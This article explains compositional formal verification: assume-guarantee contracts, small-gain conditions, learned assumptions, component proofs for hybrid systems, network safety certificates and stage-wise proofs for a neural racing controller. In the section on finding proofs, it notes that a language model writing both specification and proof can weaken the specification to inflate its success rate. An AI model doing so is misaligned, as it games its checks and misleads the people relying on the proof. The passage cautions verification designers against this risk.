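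The argument needs the guarantees to hold at the limiting time itself. For a continuous signal, a guarantee such as −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 will hold there because the set includes its endpoints, but −1 < y < 1 might not. For example, the signal y = t leaves the open range at t = 1. At any earlier time we can extend the proof by half the time remaining, but the extensions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never take it past t = 1. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas needed open guarantees in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, so they required a single δ by which the proof can be extended at every time. An earlier version of the work, *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, proves the result by ordinary induction in steps of length δ.

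Many physical models do not need strong satisfaction. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even in loops, when the contracts only keep signals within fixed sets, the input sets are closed and bounded, and the equations are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the state or input changes the rates by at most a fixed multiple of it. The square root is not Lipschitz because it is infinitely steep at 0. The equations for two rooms that each warm or cool towards the other's temperature are Lipschitz. If both rooms start between 0 and 30 °C, neither can leave that range while the other stays inside, so both stay inside forever.

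### When do numerical promises fit together?

So far each contract has had a fixed assumption and a fixed guarantee. Often the guarantee depends on a number in the assumption, as in "the harder the car brakes, the larger the sensor's error". Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, treat such contracts by tracking only the numbers. Suppose braking tips the car forward and disturbs its camera, and write E for the largest sensor error in metres and B for the hardest braking in m/s². Let the two contracts be:

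- Sensor: E ≤ 0.5 + 0.25B
- Controller: B ≤ 1 + 2E

The factors 0.25 and 2 are the gains. Substituting the second line into the first gives E ≤ 0.75 + 0.5E, and therefore E ≤ 1.5 m and B ≤ 4 m/s². The number 0.5 in front of E is the product of the gains. In general, if the gains are γ₁ and γ₂ and the constant terms are β₁ and β₂, the small-gain condition is

γ₁γ₂ < 1,

and the first component's output is then at most (β₁ + γ₁β₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

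If the controller reacts more strongly to error, so that B ≤ 1 + 5E, the product of the gains is 1.25. Substitution then gives E ≤ 0.75 + 1.25E, which is true for every positive E and so does not bound the error. An error of 0.75 m permits braking at 4.75 m/s², which permits an error of about 1.7 m. That error permits braking at about 9.4 m/s², and the permitted values continue to grow without limit.

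The algebra in the first case has a gap, because subtracting 0.5E from both sides is valid only if E is finite. One of two ways to close the gap is to start from a limit that holds whatever the other component does. If the brakes can never exceed 10 m/s², the error is at most 3 m. That limits the braking to 7 m/s², which in turn limits the error to 2.25 m, and repeating the argument shrinks the bounds towards 1.5 m and 4 m/s². According to Saoud and colleagues, the main result of Kim and colleagues requires an unconditional starting limit like this and covers only discrete time.

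The other way is to prove the loop directly. If there is a one-step delay and both signals start within their bounds, induction works, since braking of at most 4 m/s² keeps the next error within 1.5 m, and an error within 1.5 m keeps the next braking to at most 4 m/s². For continuous signals, Saoud and colleagues assume a bound slightly larger than the one they need to prove. This margin gives strong satisfaction, because a continuous signal takes some time to cross it. They apply this to one component that feeds back into itself, with gain γ < 1 and constant β. If it starts within β/(1 − γ), it stays there.

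A system can fail the condition and still be safe. Suppose dx/dt = −x + w, which has a gain of 1 from w to x, and the controller sets w = −2x, which has a gain of 2. The product of the gains is 2, so the condition fails, but the combined equation is dx/dt = −3x and x shrinks to 0. If the controller instead sets w = +2x, the gains are the same, but the combined equation is dx/dt = x and any nonzero x grows in magnitude without limit. The condition depends only on the sizes of the gains, not on whether the feedback opposes or reinforces a disturbance, and controllers are usually designed to oppose disturbances.

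Kim and colleagues' theorem also applies to properties other than bounds on size, including some liveness properties, and they used it to certify that congestion on two connected stretches of freeway would be only intermittent. Engineers also apply small-gain conditions to larger physical networks. But the condition checks contracts that someone has already written, and *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) points out that if it fails, it is unclear how to change them. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) consider designing contracts for circular reasoning much harder than using existing ones.

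## Where do the assumptions come from, and does splitting save work?

Whichever proof rule an engineer chooses, someone has to supply the assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable abstract models of the other components, which serve as the assumptions.

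An assumption must be weak enough for the rest of the system to satisfy and strong enough to prove the property. In the braking example, the original sensor's error is at most 2 m, and the contracts of the controller and brakes rule out a collision only if the error stays below 3 m. Assuming a limit of 1 m would prove safety, but the sensor does not meet that limit. A limit of 4 m is too loose to prove safety, although the sensor meets it. The sensor also meets a limit of 2.5 m, which is tight enough to prove safety.

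### The weakest assumption

The 3 m threshold is a simple case of a weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the environment that still ensures the property. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, define it for components with finitely many states. Given a component M₁ and a safety property P, the weakest assumption A_w is the one for which, whatever the other component M₂ is,

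M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P if and only if M₂ satisfies A_w.

A_w mentions only the actions at the interface between the two components. It allows every sequence of those actions that cannot lead M₁ to violate P. An assumption A is therefore usable exactly when

behaviours of M₂ ⊆ A ⊆ A_w,

where the behaviours of M₂ are those visible at the interface. If M₂ can do something outside A_w, no assumption will work, because the system really does violate P. Otherwise M₂ and A_w are both valid choices, but either may be too large to save any work. The aim is to find something simpler between them.

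### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated this search in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003) using L*, a learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of sequences by constructing a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects each sequence. Here the unknown set is A_w, and a model checker answers the algorithm's queries.

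Some of the questions are about single sequences. To find out whether a sequence belongs to A_w, the model checker runs M₁ in an environment that performs exactly that sequence. The answer is yes if M₁ cannot violate P. Once L* has enough answers, it proposes an automaton A as the assumption, and the model checker tests the premises of the proof rule:

1. Does M₁ satisfy P under A? If not, A is too weak, and the counterexample is a sequence that A should exclude.
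2. If M₁ passes, does M₂ satisfy A? If so, the proof is complete.
3. If M₂ fails, the tool replays the counterexample on M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the tool has found a real fault in the system. If M₁ does not, A is too strong, and the counterexample is a sequence that A should allow.

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a small communication channel. A sender, M₁, takes in an item (*input*), passes it on (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*). A receiver, M₂, waits for *send*, delivers the item (*output*) and then performs *ack*. The property P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The assumption can involve only the actions *send*, *output* and *ack*.

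L* begins with very short sequences. *Output* is not allowed, because nothing has been input yet. *Send* is allowed. *Ack* is also allowed, because the sender cannot take part in an *ack* before a *send*, so the sequence never happens and does no harm. L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that is allowed after one but not after the other. It has not yet found one for *send* and the empty sequence, so its first proposal has a single state, in which *send* and *ack* are always allowed and *output* never is.

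This proposal is too weak because it lets the sender perform *input, send, ack, input*, which has two inputs with no output between them. At the interface, the counterexample is *send, ack*, which shows that *ack* is harmless at the start but harmful straight after a *send*. L* therefore adds a state for "just after a *send*". In this state *ack* is forbidden, and either *output* or another *send* leads back to the starting state. The sender satisfies P under this two-state assumption, and the receiver satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

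A change to the receiver shows that the two-state assumption is stronger than A_w. Suppose the receiver can accept several sends before it delivers anything. It can then perform *send, send, output*, which the assumption forbids because the second *send* leads back to the state where *output* is not allowed. The tool replays the sequence on the sender, which never sends twice without an acknowledgement and so does not violate P, which means the assumption was too strong. After two more proposals, L* reaches A_w, which has four states, and the property holds for the new receiver too.

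The procedure always terminates, because L* reaches A_w if nothing settles the question sooner. If the automaton for A_w has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, each with more states than the last. The number of questions about single sequences grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of interface actions and m is the length of the longest counterexample. If the computer runs out of memory first, the latest proposal still roughly describes what the component needs from its surroundings.

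### Does it beat checking the whole system?

Cobleigh and colleagues tried their tool on a model of the software that executes plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. They checked the property that once the main component has read a shared variable, a second component must not read it until the main one has cleared it. The tool found a real violation using its fourth proposed assumption, which had five states. Its largest check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for checking the whole system at once. But learning took 8.6 seconds, while checking the whole system took 0.5. The researchers expected the memory savings to outweigh the extra time, which could only be true for much larger systems than this one.

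Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke tested that expectation in 2006 and published a fuller evaluation, *Breaking up is hard to do*, in 2008. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system's components into two groups. A system with n components has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, or 511 for ten components. They ran two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of their repeated tasks.

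In most cases, splitting didn't make it possible to verify larger systems than monolithic checking could. In the few cases where it did, the systems were only a few sizes larger. The 2006 version called this result discouraging, though preliminary, and said it raised doubts about the usefulness of the approach. The study tried every two-way split, so badly chosen ones can't explain the result, but splitting into more parts might do better.

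Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 2006 study more favorably. It covered four properties of a model of a self-service gas station and nine of Chiron, a graphical user interface. For most of these properties, they write, learning did better than monolithic checking and needed assumptions with only one state. The two accounts can both be right if splitting saved work on systems of a given size but did not much increase the largest size that could be checked.

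For their own experiments they picked some of the harder properties, split the systems into more than two parts, and added an improvement called alphabet refinement. In one of their examples, two clients share a resource through a server. The interface has eight actions, and L* learns an eight-state assumption. With only the four actions for granting and cancelling a reservation, three states are enough. The improved tool therefore starts with only the interface actions that appear in the property. If a counterexample is spurious given the whole interface, the tool adds some of the missing actions and tries again. Without this refinement, learning on the multi-part splits exceeded the limits of 30 minutes or 1 GB in all but one case.

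| System | Learning, with refinement | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 46.9 s, 5.3 MB | 0.8 s, 6.3 MB |
| Chiron, first property, size 5 | 6.6 s, 7.8 MB | 1.2 s, 13.4 MB |
| Chiron, second property, size 5 | Did not finish | 1.5 s, 15.7 MB |
| Mars Exploration Rover, 5 users | 35.2 s, 19.0 MB | 27.7 s, 14.2 MB |
| Mars Exploration Rover, 6 users | 91.8 s, 47.1 MB | Ran out of memory |

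Monolithic checking was faster in 15 of the 16 cases in this comparison. The exception was the largest rover model, in which six users compete for shared resources. Only the learning tool finished checking that model. A different proof rule, which learns an assumption for every component at once, checked the second Chiron property in 58 seconds. The researchers also had to choose an order for the components in advance. They chose it by listing all possible orders, which was not always feasible.

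The trend in these experiments favours splitting as systems grow, but splitting saved work on only one model at one size. The experiments all date from 2008 or earlier and cover only small finite-state models of software.

### The worst case

Checking a given assumption takes fairly little computation, because the number of joint states is at most the product of the sizes of the component, the assumption and the property. But the assumption itself may be enormous.

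Suppose a component receives messages marked 0 or 1, and fails if a "commit" arrives when the 20th most recent message was marked 1. A model of this component needs only about 20 states, because a state may have several successors for the same action. At any message marked 1, the model can either start counting the messages that follow or keep waiting for a later 1. But the automata that L* learns have only one successor for each action, so the weakest assumption has to keep track of the last 20 marks, which takes 2²⁰ states, or more than a million. A much simpler assumption, such as "every message is marked 0", would also prove the property if the other component satisfied it.

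Some safe systems with many components almost certainly have no small assumptions for a learning algorithm or AI model to find. Deciding whether n finite components running together avoid every bad state is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. If every safe system had assumptions of reasonable size, a list of them would be a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. The problem would then belong to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have such proofs, and NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist believes.

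Contracts in temporal logic have a similar problem. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* notes that removing internal signals exactly can require complementing an automaton, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Its procedures instead compute a less precise contract that is still sound.

These results mean that the savings from splitting a system depend on its design and on where it is split. Savings may still be possible on the systems that engineers build, which are usually designed with narrow interfaces.

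### Splitting the invariant instead

Researchers have since looked for better ways to split a system. In 2024 Ian Dardik, April Porter and Eunsuk Kang proposed recomposition, which breaks a specification into small components and then regroups them into new ones that are easier to verify.

Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply splitting to invariants. They want to verify protocols for any number of participants, which finite-state methods such as L* generally can't do. An invariant for a whole protocol tends to be complicated because every step of every component has to preserve it. They instead give each component a contract and look for a local invariant, which only that component's steps have to preserve. The local invariants joined by "and" form an invariant for the whole system.

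Their first case study was Two Phase Commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to commit or abort a transaction. The safety property is that no two databases disagree. An existing tool, Endive, found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.8 seconds. After the split, the slowest component took 30.4 seconds, so running the searches in parallel cut the wait by about 13%. But another component took 15.4 seconds, so the split used more computing time in total.

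The second case study was a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of its data consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol, and the researchers had to write an invariant by hand. After they split the protocol into three components, Endive found an invariant for the smallest in 19.8 seconds but failed on the other two, which again needed handwritten invariants. The clearest gain was in the length of the machine-checked proofs, which fell from 1,686 steps for the whole protocol to 372 for the three components combined (61, 123 and 188).

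One of the contracts also makes the protocol easier to change. The component that stores the log assumes that each term of office has at most one leader, and the component that runs elections guarantees it. An engineer could replace the election scheme without redoing the log's proof, as long as the new scheme kept that guarantee.

Dardik and Kang chose both splits and wrote all the contracts between components by hand, and their times do not include that work. They consider automating it a substantial research problem.

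### Finding a proof and choosing what to prove

A bad assumption between two components wastes time but cannot make a false property provable, because the tool checks both premises. The assumption can therefore safely come from L*, an engineer or a language model. The same is true of invariants and of whole proofs in a proof assistant. If a language model proposes a correct invariant once in 20 attempts and each check takes three seconds, the search takes a minute on average.

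The specification of the whole system has no such safeguard. If the same model writes specifications and gets one in 20 wrong, a proof checker will accept correct proofs of the wrong statements. For example, a car whose sensor detects nothing satisfies the specification "the car never hits an obstacle that its sensor has detected", even if it hits every obstacle in its path. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can also make its task easier by weakening the specification, so a high proof success rate means little unless somebody else sets the specification.

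The description of the environment needs the same care. Dardik and Kang introduce their method with a toy version of Two Phase Commit that assumes a perfect network, whereas the full version allows for messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all. A proof of the toy version is correct, but it doesn't apply to a network that loses messages. Learning can help by working out what a component requires of its environment. Cobleigh and colleagues point out that L* can learn the weakest assumption even without a model of M₂, but an engineer still has to judge whether the real environment satisfies it.

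## How is a physical system split in space?

A brake controller makes decisions at separate instants, but the car keeps moving between them. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion is a hybrid system. A contract for one of its components has to hold throughout the motion, including between decisions.

### Components with continuous motion

Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, describes such systems as hybrid programs. A hybrid program can set a variable to a particular value or an arbitrary one, test a condition, choose between alternatives, and repeat. It can also let variables follow a differential equation for as long as a stated condition holds. The formula

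φ → [α]ψ

means that if φ holds at the start, then ψ holds after every run of the program α. A run may stop at any moment of the motion, so ψ has to hold along the way as well as at the end.

Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016), in *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*, used this logic to split a vehicle's cruise control into a controller, which chooses a target speed, and an actuator, which adjusts the real speed v. The actuator repeats this cycle:

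1. It receives a target speed w, which can be anything from 0 to the maximum speed V.
2. It sets the acceleration to a = (w − v)/ε, where ε is the length of the cycle.
3. The speed follows dv/dt = a for at most ε seconds.

The actuator's contract is that if v starts between 0 and V, it stays there. To prove this, note that s seconds into a cycle the speed is

v + (w − v)s/ε = (1 − s/ε)v + (s/ε)w.

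This is a weighted average of v and w, so it lies between them. Both are between 0 and V, so "v is between 0 and V" is an invariant.

The controller reads the speed and picks any target speed from 0 to V that is within δ of the current speed. This limits the acceleration to δ/ε. For example, if δ is 0.3 m/s and a cycle lasts 0.1 s, the car never speeds up or slows down at more than 3 m/s².

In this method, a component consists of a controller and the differential equations for its own motion, either of which may be empty. Its interface lists the inputs, with an assumption about each, and the outputs, with a guarantee about each. Components may share constants and a clock but no other variables. Before connecting an output to an input, an engineer must prove that the output's guarantee implies the input's assumption. For example, a controller that requests speeds up to 70 can drive an actuator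 that accepts speeds up to 100, but not if the two limits are swapped.

The composition theorem states that if every component satisfies its contract and every connection passes this check, the connected system satisfies all the contracts. The controller and the actuator can safely rely on each other because the controller chooses each target using a speed from an earlier cycle. The theorem also covers every order in which the controllers might run. A model of the whole system would have to list these orders, and there are 120 for just five components.

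### Why contracts needed rates of change

The 2016 contracts could only confine a signal to a fixed range, which is enough for a car's speed but not for a pedestrian's position. If a robot's contract specifies only that a pedestrian is somewhere in the room, no part of the room is safe for the robot to drive in.

Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, therefore let contracts refer to the previous reading. A change contract limits how much a signal can change from one reading to the next, and a rate contract makes this limit proportional to the time between them. For an obstacle with maximum speed S, the rate contract is

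|new position − previous position| ≤ S × elapsed time.

The shared clock ensures that the robot and obstacle components use the same elapsed time. A fixed limit on how far the obstacle moves between readings would not work, because nothing in its component determines how often the robot takes a reading. If the interval were long enough, the obstacle could move any distance.

In the 2018 example, a remote control sends the robot a requested speed d, and the robot's controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The robot accepts the request only if the measured gap to the obstacle is more than (d + S)ε, where S is the obstacle's maximum speed, and otherwise stops. If d is 2 m/s, S is 1.5 m/s and ε is 0.1 s, the gap must be more than 0.35 m. Before the controller next runs, the robot moves at most 0.2 m and the obstacle at most 0.15 m, so they can't meet. A real robot would also need room to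 brake, but the model assumes it stops instantly. The safety property covers only collisions while the robot is moving, since a stationary robot can't stop someone from walking into it.

If the sensor can be wrong by up to Λ, the connection check fails. The previous reading may be too low by Λ and the new one too high by Λ, so the measured position can change by 2Λ more than the real one. Müller and colleagues repair the proof by adding 2Λ to the robot's assumption. The robot's controller then has to change because it needs a larger gap.

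### Proving the whole automatically

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in differential dynamic logic and, like Lean and Isabelle, relies on a small trusted core. Müller and colleagues implemented the composition theorem as a tactic, a program outside the core that builds a complete proof for each new system. If a bug in the tactic produces an invalid proof, the core rejects it. Adding the theorem to the core as a new rule would have been efficient, but a mistake in its many side conditions could have caused the core to accept false proofs.

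The tactic works by induction over control cycles. Its invariant combines the components' invariants with the statement that connected inputs and outputs agree. To show that a cycle preserves one component's invariant, the tactic replaces the signals from other components with arbitrary values that satisfy the input assumptions. The connection checks justify this step. The other components' controllers and equations no longer affect the result, so the tactic removes them. The remaining goal is the one the engineer has already proved for that component.

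Müller and colleagues compared this method with monolithic proofs of four small systems. The times by parts include the connection checks and the tactic.

| System | Time by parts | Time for the whole | Manual steps by parts | Manual steps for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 s | 1,934 s | 0 | 0 |
| Train and radio controller | 914 s | 15,306 s | 0 | 0 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle in a plane | 718 s | 902 s | 31 | 96 |
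| Adaptive cruise control | 753 s | 568 s | 50 | 131 |

(The published total for the train is 873 s, but the listed times of its parts add up to 914 s.)

Proving the parts separately was 10 to 17 times faster for the two systems that KeYmaera X could prove without help. For the other two, it took about as long but needed less than half as many manual steps. The adaptive cruise control took longer to prove in parts because its model was already small and splitting it added variables, such as the start time of each stretch of motion. The comparison does not include the work of designing the contracts. Müller and colleagues left open whether people find it easier to design a system from components.

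### How much does reuse save?

*Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses the same logic and prover for an unmanned vehicle that follows another vehicle along the hard shoulder of a road. It describes the vehicle with skill graphs. A skill is a capability such as braking or keeping a distance, and arrows connect each skill to the skills it depends on. The guarantees of the lower skills become assumptions for the higher ones. For example, the skill that controls forward motion guarantees a speed of at most 2.7 m/s and assumes the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² or more. Skills may not depend on each other in a circle.

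One graph covered keeping a distance, another covered staying on the shoulder, and a third combined the two. Proving the four skills that involve both motion and a control algorithm took 32,662 steps in total. Reusing those proofs saved about 53% of the 69,093 steps needed to prove all three graphs from scratch, which means proving the forward-motion skill three times and each of the others twice. Proving only the combined graph would have taken 32,662 steps with or without reuse, so the experiment measures the benefit of reusing proofs and doesn't show that splitting a system makes its first proof take fewer steps.

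Knüppel and colleagues also built a monolithic model of the vehicle, but they report no step count for it. Its proof needed manual guidance, whereas KeYmaera X proved three of the four skills automatically. They found deliberately introduced faults more easily in the skill graph, but they caution that this finding needs a larger test.

### Networks of similar parts

The 2016 method excludes what Müller and colleagues call physical entanglement, such as robots that push each other. But in many large systems the parts affect each other physically. For example, heat flows between neighbouring rooms, and one power station's output affects the rest of the grid.

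Ghasemi and colleagues handle linear networks of this kind by giving each subsystem a set of states that it must stay in. Each subsystem's equation includes terms for its neighbours' states. The method replaces these terms with a disturbance that can take any value the neighbours' sets allow. Each subsystem then needs a controller that keeps it in its own set under any such disturbance.

Their sets are zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding one point from each of a list of line segments. In two dimensions, this gives shapes such as parallelograms and hexagons. Zonotopes are easy to compute with. A linear equation turns one zonotope into another by transforming each segment, and adding a disturbance makes the list of segments longer. A linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, can establish that one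 zonotope lies inside another.

The sizes of the sets still have to be chosen. A subsystem disturbs its neighbours less if it stays in a smaller set, but a smaller set is harder to stay in. Ghasemi and colleagues define a score for how far the subsystems overshoot the sets their contracts require them to stay in. A score of zero means that all the contracts fit together. The score is a convex function of the sizes, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest score. Each subsystem solves its own small linear program to find which size changes would lower the score. If the lowest possible score is above zero, the method can't prove the network safe, but the network may still be safe.

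Linear programs can also check contracts before anyone has designed the components. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2021) considers contracts that limit how signals may change from one step to the next. Under a mild condition, checking two consecutive steps is enough to decide whether the contracts of two components in a chain refine the contract for the whole. The number of linear programs grows in proportion to the number of requirements. The method covers chains of components but not feedback loops.

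### What a worst-case neighbour costs

A simple network shows when sets like these exist. Suppose each subsystem has one number to control, its deviation from a target. At each step a fraction a of the deviation remains, each of k neighbours adds up to c times its own deviation, and outside disturbances add up to d. If every deviation is at most r, the next one is at most (a + kc)r + d. The contract "stay within r" therefore works if a + kc < 1 and

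r ≥ d/(1 − a − kc).

Weak coupling makes c small, narrow interfaces make k small, and d has to be finite. With a = 0.5, c = 0.04 and d = 0.1, a subsystem with five neighbours can stay within about 0.33. The range grows to 1 with ten neighbours and to 5 with twelve, and no range works with thirteen.

The benchmark that Ghasemi and colleagues used has this problem. It scatters subsystems with two state variables each over a square and couples those that are close together, so subsystems in a larger network have more neighbours. For 50 subsystems, their method took 3.6 seconds on a laptop, while a single large linear program took 961 seconds. For 10,000 subsystems, it took 217 seconds, not counting the time to set up the problems. But to keep the problem solvable, they reduced the coupling parameter from 0.1 to 0.00001. By the benchmark's formula, the neighbours of a typical subsystem can together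 shift it by at most about 0.5 per step in the network of 50. In the network of 10,000, they can shift it by at most about 0.01, compared with 0.2 from outside disturbances, so that network was close to 10,000 separate problems.

Stronger coupling can make a safe system impossible to prove safe in this way. Let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature and y the deviation of its cooler from normal output, in suitable units. At each step,

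next x = 0.5x − 0.6y
next y = 0.5y + 0.6x.

A warm room makes the cooler work harder, which cools the room. Suppose both deviations start between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that x² + y² is multiplied by 0.61 at each step. This sum starts at 2 or less, so x never goes beyond √2 (about 1.41) in either direction, and the system is safe.

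We now try to give the room a range r₁ and the cooler a range r₂. In the worst case, the room stays within its range only if 0.5r₁ + 0.6r₂ ≤ r₁, so r₁ must be at least 1.2 times r₂. By the same reasoning, r₂ must be at least 1.2 times r₁. No positive numbers satisfy both conditions, so the proof fails. It fails because the room's contract allows the cooler to be at its weakest whenever the room is at its hottest, at every step. The real cooler can't keep doing that, because it responds to the room. If both factors of 0.6 were 0.4, a range of 1 would work for both the room and the cooler.

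An engineer could solve the problem by treating the room and the cooler as one component, but in a strongly coupled network this could mean merging all the components into one.

### Certificates that add up

Another solution is to keep track of how each neighbour's influence depends on the subsystem's own state. The equations for the room and the cooler give

next x² = 0.61x² + (0.36y² − 0.36x² − 0.6xy)
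next y² = 0.61y² + (0.36x² − 0.36y² + 0.6xy).

Each line concerns only one component and can be proved separately. When the lines are added, the terms in brackets cancel, so x² + y² shrinks. The total never exceeds 2, so x can't reach 1.5, which would require a total of at least 2.25. This kind of argument, called dissipativity, treats x² and y² like stored energy and the brackets like energy supplied by the neighbour. The only check on the whole network is that the supplies add up to zero or less. The xy term shows whether the neighbour opposes or reinforces a deviation, which a range can't show.

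The sum x² + y² is a barrier certificate. It works like the certificates described earlier but with the opposite sign, so it is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), constructing a certificate for a large network as a whole is intractable, and methods that combine local certificates mostly use dissipativity or the small-gain condition.

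Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, use the small-gain condition. Each local certificate Bᵢ has to satisfy

dBᵢ/dt ≤ −εᵢBᵢ + ρᵢ‖wᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ is the combined input from the neighbours. The first term is the rate at which the certificate falls by itself, and the second is how fast the neighbours can push it up. The certificates combine if the falling outweighs the pushing. The method computes each certificate and its controller from one noisy recording of the subsystem, without a full model. It does need to know how the subsystems are connected, and that their equations are polynomials of limited degree. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of subsystems, and Akbarzadeh and colleagues report simulations with 2,000 dimensions. That is a tenth of the size of the largest linear benchmark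 from 2020, but it covers nonlinear systems with unknown equations.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses dissipativity and also works from samples. It requires each subsystem to be monotone, meaning that a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. The possible states and inputs are divided into boxes. The subsystem's response at the top corner of a box is then an upper limit for the whole box, so a finite number of samples can cover infinitely many states. The whole network does not have to be monotone. For example, the room and cooler are each monotone if the room's input is −y, even though together they oscillate. However, no finite set of samples can show that a subsystem is monotone, so this has to be known from its physics.

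Certificates for a whole network can also prove less than they seem to. Alavi and colleagues define the network's unsafe set as the product of the local unsafe sets, so a state counts as unsafe only if every subsystem is unsafe at once. For a building, a safety proof would then show that the rooms never all overheat together, but one room could still overheat. Adding up certificates also makes single failures harder to rule out as a network grows. If 1,000 rooms can each start with x² as high as 1, the total can start at 1,000, and proving that the total never rises does not rule out x² reaching 2.25 in one room. Contracts that give each room its own range avoid this weakness, but they need the weaker coupling.

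The number of subsystems is also a poor measure of progress, because some certificates do not depend on it. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) derives barrier certificates for networks of infinitely many subsystems from certificates for each subsystem.

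## How is a long run split in time?

Long runs are hard to verify even when the system is small. Reachability tools compute each step's overapproximation from the previous one, so the error usually builds up. After enough steps, spurious counterexamples can make the proof fail. Splitting the run into shorter stages limits this build-up.

Each stage needs an entry set, which contains the states in which the stage may start. The stage-chaining rule has two premises:

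1. Every run of a stage that starts in its entry set stays safe and finishes the stage within a fixed time.
2. Every state in which a stage can finish lies in the entry set of each stage that may come next.

If the system starts in the entry set of its first stage, then every possible sequence of stages is safe. The proof is by induction over stages. The first premise guarantees that the current stage is safe, and the second guarantees that the system ends it in the entry set of the next stage. This is Hoare's method for programs, with entry sets as preconditions. The first premise also implies a liveness property, because it guarantees that each stage finishes in a fixed time, so the system will complete any finite sequence of stages.

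If each of a racetrack's 20 segments can be any of five kinds, there are about 95 trillion possible tracks. The rule covers all of them with only five stage proofs and 25 checks of the transitions between stages.

### A racing car on any track

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car. The car travels at up to 2.4 m/s and detects the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A neural controller reads 21 of these distances and sets the steering ten times a second. The track is 1.5 m wide and has straights and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

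The researchers trained one network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree right turns. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Mirrored versions of the networks handle left turns, and the 90-degree network also drives the straight segments. The reward penalised crashing and also drifting from the middle of the track, so that the car would leave each segment in a good position to start the next. The researchers also trained single, larger networks on a whole track, but none completed a lap, though a different reward or a still larger network might have worked.

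The car also has to determine which kind of segment it is in. Six small networks, together called the mode predictor, estimate the segment type from the LiDAR readings and select a controller. They are sometimes wrong, for example when a sharp turn is beyond the sensor's 5 m range and looks like a straight. The stage proofs therefore cover the whole controller, including the mode predictor's wrong predictions.

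A program chose the entry sets by simulation. It ran the car from random points in a candidate entry set, and if a run finished outside the next entry set, it enlarged that set to include the new state. It gave up if the enlarged set would contain a state known to lead to a crash. Since any segment can follow any other, all five kinds ended up with the same entry set:

- The car is 0.75 to 0.83 m from the left wall.
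- It is at most 0.24 m past the start of the segment.
- Its heading is within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead.
- Its speed is 2.4 m/s.

The simulations only suggested this set, so the researchers used Verisig, a reachability tool for systems with neural networks, for the proof. They enlarged the set slightly to allow for overapproximation, divided it into pieces, and verified each piece separately.

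| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.9 hours |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 hours |

These times add up to about 36,500 hours, which would take about 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core.

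The straights took little computation because they could be verified by another induction. A straight can have any length above a minimum, so no single reachability computation covers them all. The researchers instead proved that the car reaches a set of sideways positions and headings, and that it keeps returning to this set as it moves forward, though it may leave the set in between. For example, a car that points slightly to the right drifts right before the network corrects it.

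Most of the computing time for the turns came from the LiDAR sensor. When the controller received the car's exact position instead of LiDAR readings, the 90-degree right turn needed only 24 pieces, each taking about four minutes to verify. With LiDAR, the tool has to follow both cases whenever a beam may hit either of two walls. The tool also has to allow for the controller noticing a new segment up to 0.1 seconds late, by which time the car has travelled another 24 cm. Without this delay, the four turns took about 208 hours of computing in total, and including it multiplied the work by about 175.

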